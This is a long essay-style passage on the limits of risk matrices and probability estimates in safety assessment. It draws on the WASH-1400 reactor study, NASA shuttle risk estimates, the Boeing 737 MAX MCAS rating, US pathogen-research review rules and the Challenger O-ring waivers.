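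They tested this on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. They took the frequencies mostly from records of blood donors for 1987 to 1996 and judged the severities themselves, on a scale that rose tenfold at each step. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's example requires. But the matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly, with larger calculated risks in the medium category than in the low one. The researchers got a reversal only after adding four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Range compression occurred with the real infections alone, as the largest risk in the low category was about a thousand times the smallest.

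The data also cast doubt on the calculated risks. Epstein-Barr virus, which nine in ten donors carried, scores 90 and HIV scores 0.1, but hardly anyone would conclude that hospitals should worry 900 times as much about Epstein-Barr. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a sensible ranking only if the severity scores are sensible, and here those scores were also judgements.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example of Cox's that uses an earlier version of the American military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as Frequent, but each one-ounce spill is Negligible, so the first leak gets a Medium rating and the second gets High. Over a week the first leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. (If the worry is fire rather than pollution,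 ten pounds at once may really be worse, so the team has to decide what harm it is rating before it can call the ranking wrong.)

Many companies also give each category a number and multiply the numbers, and the ranking can then depend on whether high or low numbers mean a worse hazard. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at 30 oil-industry papers that demonstrated matrices. Higher numbers meant worse hazards in 25 of them, and lower numbers did in the other five, according to JPT. Suppose hazard A is the rarest and most severe kind on two five-point scales, and hazard B is moderately likely and fairly mild. If higher numbers are worse, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so B ranks first. If the scales are reversed, the same hazards score 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 4 = 12, and A ranks first because lower scores are now worse.

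A team can also lower a rating, even unintentionally, by dividing a hazard into parts. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting, using a matrix in which an outcome with a probability below 10 percent triggers no warning. One forecast gives a 9 percent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11 percent chance of moderate rain and nothing worse. Only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first implies a 27 percent chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke fix this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", so that each category's probability includes the probability of more severe outcomes.

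Hazard logs are open to the same error, because each entry is rated separately and a matrix has no rule for combining ratings. If there are a hundred separate ways to lose a spacecraft, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the total chance of losing it is about one in 10,000, but the log could show them as a hundred Medium entries.

### How people read a matrix

The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, has used a matrix with five likelihood categories, each about five times as likely as the one before. The 2017 edition labelled the categories 1 to 5, so a reader could easily assume the steps were equal. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how people interpreted this format in two randomised online experiments (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021).

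The first study involved 1,426 adults, matched to the UK population by age and sex. Each person saw imaginary flood risks in one of four forms: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells increased in size towards the top right, or a short paragraph. People did well on simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, averaging 6.8 out of 8 with the standard matrix and 6.5 with the text. Harder questions asked them to compare changes, such as which of two flood defences had reduced a likelihood more. On these, they averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only people who saw the matrix with cells of increasing size scored significantly higher than those who read the text, and they averaged only 7.75.

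In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changing the labels made much more difference. People who saw the categories labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 out of 18 on the harder questions, while those who saw 1 to 5 averaged 7.6. Part of this gain came from questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost read off the new labels. But most of the gain remained when the researchers left those questions out. Even with the better labels, people got more than two-fifths of the harder questions wrong on average.

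Most of the participants were new to matrices, and each matrix showed only one or two risks, so the scores may not apply to professional risk managers reading a crowded chart. Experts can make this kind of mistake too, though. In a survey of ecologists that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93 percent read an ordinary graph correctly, but only 56 percent did so when both axes were logarithmic. The experiments also had to assume that each impact category is five times as bad as the last, whereas the register only ranks its categories. Labels such as 625 could make a rough judgement look like a measurement.

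### What a matrix is still good for

The practitioner Julian Talbot objects that Cox's criticisms apply to badly designed matrices, and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix in practice. He has a point about size, because each box in a larger matrix covers a narrower range. But adding boxes doesn't help with an open-ended top category or with hazards that a team has split up.

A better defence is that the rating may matter less than the conversation needed to reach it. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use matrices to prompt themselves to think through what could happen and what they could do about it. If an engineer calls the valve's failure Occasional and a colleague calls it Remote, they can discuss why they disagree. If they write down their reasons, a later reader can check them against what happened. The US Department of Defense supports this by requiring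 each programme to record any numerical definitions of probability that it uses.

Replacing a risk matrix's categories with ordinary prose could well make risk estimates more ambiguous. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who took the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. A matrix with defined categories at least narrows the range of interpretations.

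Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep their matrices but use the results to inform decisions instead of driving them, and the Ministry of Defence similarly describes the matrix as a screening tool. This limited role seems reasonable for everyday hazards, although Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. For a catastrophic hazard, the useful parts of the exercise are the discussion and the written reasons, which a manager cannot get from a coloured square alone.

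### A number for a reactor accident

Krisper proposes replacing matrices with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty. The best-known early attempt to do this for a catastrophic hazard was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen finished in 1975.

The team began with events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power. At each stage it considered whether the next safety system would work or fail, so each starting event branched into many possible sequences. It estimated how often pumps, valves and operators failed, multiplied the probabilities along each branch, and added up the branches that ended in a melted core. This gave about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. According to the study, most core melts would do limited harm outside the plant. It estimated that an accident in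 a fleet of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would. For that comparison, the team counted only deaths soon after the accident, not later deaths from cancer.

This was a great improvement on calling core melts "Class 9" and not discussing them. But the study's numbers were much easier to quote than its caveats, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group of outside experts to review it. According to Chilk's memorandum, the group concluded in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The study had put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. If the reviewers were right, the true figure could lie well above or below that range.

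The Commission accepted the review in January 1979 and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The Three Mile Island accident happened ten weeks later.

WASH-1400 found that small leaks, interruptions to normal operation and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks in the design basis, and its reviewers complained that the regulator had not adjusted its priorities to match. The accident at Three Mile Island was of the kind the study had pointed to. A relief valve stuck open after a routine interruption and slowly drained the cooling water, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency pumps. The study had not predicted this particular accident; it analysed two plants, neither designed by the company that supplied Three Mile Island.

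It is much harder to say whether the headline number was right. American power reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2 percent. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it could also have been bad luck. The study was more useful as a guide to which accidents deserved attention than as a measure of how safe reactors were. A regulator can use it to set priorities even if the overall estimate is wrong, provided that the errors don't mainly affect one kind of accident.

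### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In the 1980s, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew on one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers gave the lower ones. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, described the disagreement in an appendix to the commission's report.

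Feynman pointed out that at a failure rate of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Nobody had the experience to support such a claim. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 25 launches, and a safety official he consulted thought that special care might bring this down to one in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried a crew, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This was circular, since carrying a crew is a reason to want a reliable rocket but doesn't make it reliable.

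The same gap appeared in estimates for the shuttle's main engines. NASA management put the chance of failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center at one in 300. The Marshall engineers reported to the managers whose estimate was more than 300 times lower than theirs.

By the rule of thumb from the first section, the 24 successful flights before *Challenger* ruled out only failure rates above about one in eight, so they were compatible with both the managers' figure and the engineers'. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost shuttles on two of them, a rate of about one in 68. If the true rate had been one in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At a rate of one in 100, NASA should have expected to lose one or two.

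So a number can be as falsely reassuring as a coloured box. But Feynman could test the NASA managers' estimate by working out how many years of daily launches it implied for each shuttle lost. He could not have done this if they had only called the loss of a shuttle "Improbable".

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful estimate depends on the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains what this means for very small probabilities. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if the argument is unsound.

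Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that never overlap, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives:

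P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), here 10⁻⁹. For illustration, Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that disaster would be unlikely even then, again one in 1,000. The sum is:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation within the same argument would barely change the total. If the analysts lowered their estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If the report had estimated a 10 percent chance, adding a few millionths would make no practical difference.

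Ord and colleagues think that one in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved a modelling error. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

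Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis, a key part of the safety report, put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly on the grounds that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it was estimating.

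The collider's safety argument had a gap. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the gap.

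The weakest part of the method is that nobody knows what value to give P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Many mistakes in a safety argument don't make the machine dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the worked example would be about two in a billion, and the original report would be nearly right. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they say that anyone who relies on a very low value should have to argue for it, given what is at stake. For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, they suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no good argument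 for a figure that low.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares *Challenger* with the risks of advanced AI, argues that rough expert probabilities, even if little better than guesses, are unavoidable when somebody has to choose and doing nothing is also a choice. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Leaving the second term out of the formula amounts to guessing that it is zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the Geneva collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small assumes that the theory is right and correctly applied, and the chance that it isn't must be enormously larger.

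Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the 10 percent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

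The remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later safety analysis of the Geneva collider roughly followed this approach. Its first argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, just as two valves can, so a second team that starts from the first team's model adds less protection than it seems to. Ord and colleagues also suggest setting up one team to estimate the risk and another to argue that the danger is real.

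The American standard doesn't require a hazard log to record the chance that the analysis is wrong. This hardly matters for a valve that sticks every few years, but if a hazard's claimed probability is one in a billion, the chance of error could easily matter more than the entries the standard does require.

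## Hazard ratings that decide how much scrutiny follows

A risk matrix mostly helps managers decide which hazard to deal with first and who has to sign off on it. In some fields, the rating also determines how much analysis a hazard gets, how much backup the design needs, and whether anyone outside the team reviews it. This saves effort on small hazards, but if the first rating is too low, the hazard won't get the checks that might have revealed the mistake.

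### What each aviation category allows

Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by how badly it would affect the flight. The category then sets how often the failure may happen, on average, per hour of flight:

| Category | Effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significantly smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
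| Hazardous | The crew may not cope, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

European regulators had adopted these limits by the 2010s, and American manufacturers used them too. The official guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dated from 1988 and had a coarser scale. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that examined the FAA's work, called such guidance "geriatric" in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

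The category also determines how engineers have to work. They don't need to calculate the rate of a minor failure. For a catastrophic failure, they have to show that no single fault can cause it, however unlikely the fault is, and develop any software involved to the most demanding standard.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. If major failures occurred at the maximum permitted rate, the fleet would have about 30 a year, which is tolerable if crews can deal with every one. Catastrophic failures at their maximum permitted rate would occur about once every 330 years.

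### The software on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor on the side of the nose indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

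That sensor gave a false high reading on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people.

Boeing's analysis included the possibility that MCAS would wrongly move the stabiliser as far as it could, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Boeing rated this hazard "major" for normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would see the trim wheel turning or feel the control column get heavier, and that they could hold the nose up with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which tells pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser and adjust it by hand.

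The rating therefore depended on pilots reacting correctly and quickly. Boeing assumed they would take about four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to act, in line with FAA guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study to support those numbers. Unlike test pilots, who know which fault is coming, an airline crew on a routine flight doesn't expect one. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

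The "major" rating depended on crews almost never responding too late. If MCAS misfired once in 100,000 hours, as the category allows, and a resulting crash could happen only once in a billion hours, then at most one crew in 10,000 could respond too late. Boeing had some evidence that crews would not be this reliable. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that in a simulator session in November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". One slow response can't establish how often crews would be slow, but it should have raised doubts about the one-in-10,000 limit. Boeing cited the result in an internal document from 2015 onwards but never sent it to the FAA, because no specific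 rule required it to.

Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what a crew would face. The engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating the broken sensor that might have caused the movement. On the accident flights, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

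### One sensor

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. A "major" rating allowed this. Under a "catastrophic" rating, Boeing would have had to show that no single fault could cause the event, so a design that relied on one sensor couldn't have passed. In December 2015 a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The FAA certified MCAS with that vulnerability.

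Boeing used the stricter "hazardous" rating for MCAS failures during more extreme manoeuvres, but the equipment ended up with a looser requirement than the one for "major". Boeing's analysts multiplied the chance of the failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying that way. The equipment could then meet the limit of one in 10 million by failing less than once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not standard practice and thought that the one in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

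### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made the four-second assumption much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach the old limit in a little over two seconds and stop, before the pilots were expected to react. It needed about nine seconds to reach the new limit. A crew that took four seconds to react would stop it after about one degree, but a crew that took ten would get the full 2.5 degrees. If the false reading persisted, MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming.

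The rating stayed at "major". According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots try the new version in a motion simulator and concluded that the category still applied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after the version with only high-speed settings. Both accounts can be true, because the pilots could have repeated the simulator test without anyone reopening the written analysis. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the document.

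Boeing also decided that several false MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would bring the aircraft back into trim after each. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague doubted it, but added that a pilot could fight the software and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

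A severe rating elsewhere in the analysis had a similar effect. Boeing had already studied the case where one sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading, and had rated it catastrophic. It treated this worst case as covering the others, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from one sensor much more dangerous, and that fault alone is far more likely than both together.

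### What the FAA saw

The FAA's attention also depended on whether MCAS was labelled as new. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers, which record questions that the regulator and manufacturer have to settle, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the surfaces that pilots move with the column.

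The FAA at first kept the two main safety analyses covering MCAS for its own review. In December 2016 it handed approval of one to Boeing's in-house certification staff. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the other because of errors, and in the same response left Boeing's staff to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

Boeing rejected the accusation of concealment. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had expressly called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that it was technically part of speed trim, but objected to how Boeing had presented it. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also consistent with FAA guidance, and it used them for all its models. In January 2021, however, Boeing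 admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the wider range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight gives Boeing's reasoning some support. The aircraft had the same sensor fault, and the crew switched off the stabiliser's power and landed safely. However, they switched it off only after several activations, and at one point they switched it back on. Their flight shows that a crew could recover from the failure, but the rating required almost every crew to do so.

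### How certification changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that Boeing and other manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against all the alerts a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking such assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and advised the FAA to examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This would catch the MCAS error directly, because the FAA would check what happens when pilots don't respond as promptly as the rating assumes.

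The FAA's (2022) summary of its MAX review lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim MCAS could apply as separate safety issues. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column.

In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them, and required manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In August 2024 the FAA updated its main safety-assessment rule to define the more serious hazard categories and explicitly require that no single failure be catastrophic. These changes should make another failure like MCAS less likely, although the limit on delegation applies only if somebody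 recognises that a feature is critical.

### Which pathogen experiments get a special review

American rules on dangerous pathogen research also use a definition to decide how much scrutiny a proposal gets. Some experiments make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to test vaccines or to find out which natural mutations to watch for. They could also start an outbreak if the pathogen escaped or somebody misused it. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

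The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". To count, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, likely to be highly virulent, and the result of work that had increased its transmissibility or virulence. Viruses as found in nature didn't count, however dangerous. Surveillance and vaccine development were also exempt. A special committee reviewed only the projects referred to it by the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had to refer a project if it could "reasonably anticipate" that the work would create, transfer or use such a pathogen.

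By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out at the time that the framework didn't explain what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The committee saw only the projects that the agency sent, so it couldn't tell whether few projects were dangerous or the agency had missed some.

The best-known disputed case involved a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers working under the grant put spike proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a related virus. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in 2021 that it had not referred the work for further review because these bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans. That was a weak reason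 to skip review, since the experiments were meant to help find out whether such viruses threatened people. The grant required EcoHealth to report unexpectedly strong viral growth immediately. The NIH said EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH also said the bat viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have been its source.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later. The threshold for a pathogen fell from high virulence to moderate disease, and experiments that helped a pathogen evade existing immunity could now count. "Reasonably anticipated" meant that relevant experts saw a non-trivial likelihood of an outcome, even if they were not confident of it. The policy covered all federal funders of such research, and researchers had to assess their own projects before their institutions and funders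 did.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order on what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The order ended federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and told agencies to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It covered research that could have "significant societal consequences" through any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or resistant to useful drugs. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed the September deadline, and in autumn 2025 researchers were still working under both the 2024 policy and the suspension.

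### Narrow and broad definitions

People who want a broad definition argue that a pandemic can kill millions, that nobody can reliably predict what an altered virus will do, and that a review takes only weeks or months. They also distrust a system in which the agency that wants to fund a project decides whether outsiders should examine it.

Many virologists reply that almost any experiment on a pathogen could change its behaviour, and that researchers need such experiments to develop vaccines and drugs. In early 2023, more than 150 of them warned in a published defence of their field that excessive restrictions would leave the world less prepared for the next outbreak. Delay can also drive young scientists out of a subject or move the work to countries with weaker rules. In the summer of 2025, *Nature* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of projects under the executive order, including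 some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug-resistant strains because resistance is one of the main reasons treatment fails.

How broad the definition should be depends on what happens to a project that meets it. If the project gets a short outside review, a broad definition wastes some time on harmless work but gives reviewers a chance to find a dangerous project. If the project is suspended indefinitely, the same definition can stop a lot of useful work. A numerical trigger, such as the computing-power thresholds used for AI models, would be easier to apply, but nobody has a comparable way to predict how dangerous an altered virus will be. A quick review of many projects, followed by a slow review of the few that worry the reviewers, seems better than either a narrow definition or a broad ban, provided that the first reviewers don't depend on the project going ahead.

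## Critical-item lists, waivers and repeated anomalies

Boeing rated MCAS too low and so skipped analysis that might have exposed the danger. NASA, by contrast, gave its most severe rating to the joint that later destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It did so in December 1982, because a leak could kill the crew. The shuttle then flew 19 missions with the same basic joint. On the twentieth, on 28 January 1986, a joint leaked and all seven people on board died.

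### What the list recorded

NASA's *Critical Items List* sorted the shuttle's components by what would happen if they failed:

| Level | What a failure could cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of the crew or vehicle |
| 1R | Loss of the crew or vehicle, but only if the backup fails too |
| 2 | Loss of the mission |
| 2R | Loss of the mission, but only if the backup fails too |
| 3 | Anything less |

Unlike a risk matrix, the list had no column for likelihood. Analysts had to assume the worst conditions and decide whether a backup would still work. Most shuttle systems had to be "fail-safe", meaning the crew could lose a part and still end the mission safely. A Criticality 1 component didn't meet this requirement, so it could fly only with a *waiver*, a formal decision to proceed despite an unmet, stated safety requirement. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space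 Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes these rules and how they were applied to the joint.

Every Criticality 1 part on the shuttle needed a waiver, and signing waivers was a normal part of preparing to fly. The work instructions for technicians at the launch site didn't show criticality levels, so a technician could assemble a joint without learning from them that a leak might kill the crew.

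### Two seals or one

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Workers assembled the stack at the launch site, and the connections they made there were called field joints. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with putty to keep hot gas away from them. If the first ring failed, the second was supposed to seal the joint.

In 1977 Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, tested a case by filling it with water at one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened their grip on the rings. The designers had expected pressure to tighten the joint. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would matter much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, considered leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He drafted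 two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the Rogers Commission found no reply to the second.

NASA rated the joint 1R in November 1980, although the description in its entry contradicted the rating. According to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would call an item with that description Criticality 1. He was surely right, because analysts were supposed to assume the worst.

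More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers, and that December they removed the R. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as the loss of "mission, vehicle and crew". Its "rationale for retention", the argument for flying anyway, cited leak checks, test firings and the excellent record of the Air Force's Titan III rocket. Titan joints had only one O-ring, but their insulation fitted tightly enough to take most of the pressure. The shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them, so Titan's record was weaker evidence than it looked.

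A NASA headquarters official, Michael Weeks, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle managers later said that NASA had approved it so that the launch could go ahead, which Weeks denied. He recalled that people considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". Glynn Lunney, who then managed the programme, believed that the second ring would work unless several parts were at the limits of their permitted sizes. Neither the list nor the waiver contained this qualification. The managers were relying on an unwritten, milder version of the rating, so people outside their circle could not challenge it.

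Much of the other paperwork was never updated. Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no dependable backup, he would have insisted on a new design. He said this with hindsight, but he was responsible for safety across the agency and apparently hadn't learned of the re-rating.

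### Burnt rings become normal

Hot gas was never supposed to touch the O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burnt 0.053 inches into one of them. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center didn't enter the damage in its tracking system, and nobody raised it at the review before the next flight.

Further ring damage on the tenth flight, in February 1984, got more attention. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. Marshall recorded that some erosion was possible on later flights and that this was "not a constraint to future launches". The margin between the predicted and tested damage was about 5 percent (later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal).

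One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the problem worse. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks. Putty could hide a leak at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, and hot gas came through them. On the nozzle joints, near the bottom of the boosters, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest pressure to 88 percent at the highest. On the field joints, the commission's table lists damage on one of the first nine flights and six of the next 15, though its text puts the later share at more than half. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, knew that the test could cause holes, but he and his colleagues accepted them in return for a test they could trust.

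In January 1985 the shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely. An 18-page briefing at Marshall covered the problem, but by the time it reached headquarters it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". NASA had officially decided more than two years earlier that it couldn't count on the redundancy.

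### A launch constraint that stopped no launches

That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had never sealed. The ring had lost 0.171 inches of material, while the predicted maximum was 0.070 inches. The second ring was also damaged but had held.

Mulloy responded in July by imposing a *launch constraint*. The Rogers Commission understood this to mean a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy took it to mean that his team had to present the latest data before each flight and show that the damage was still within the team's experience. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

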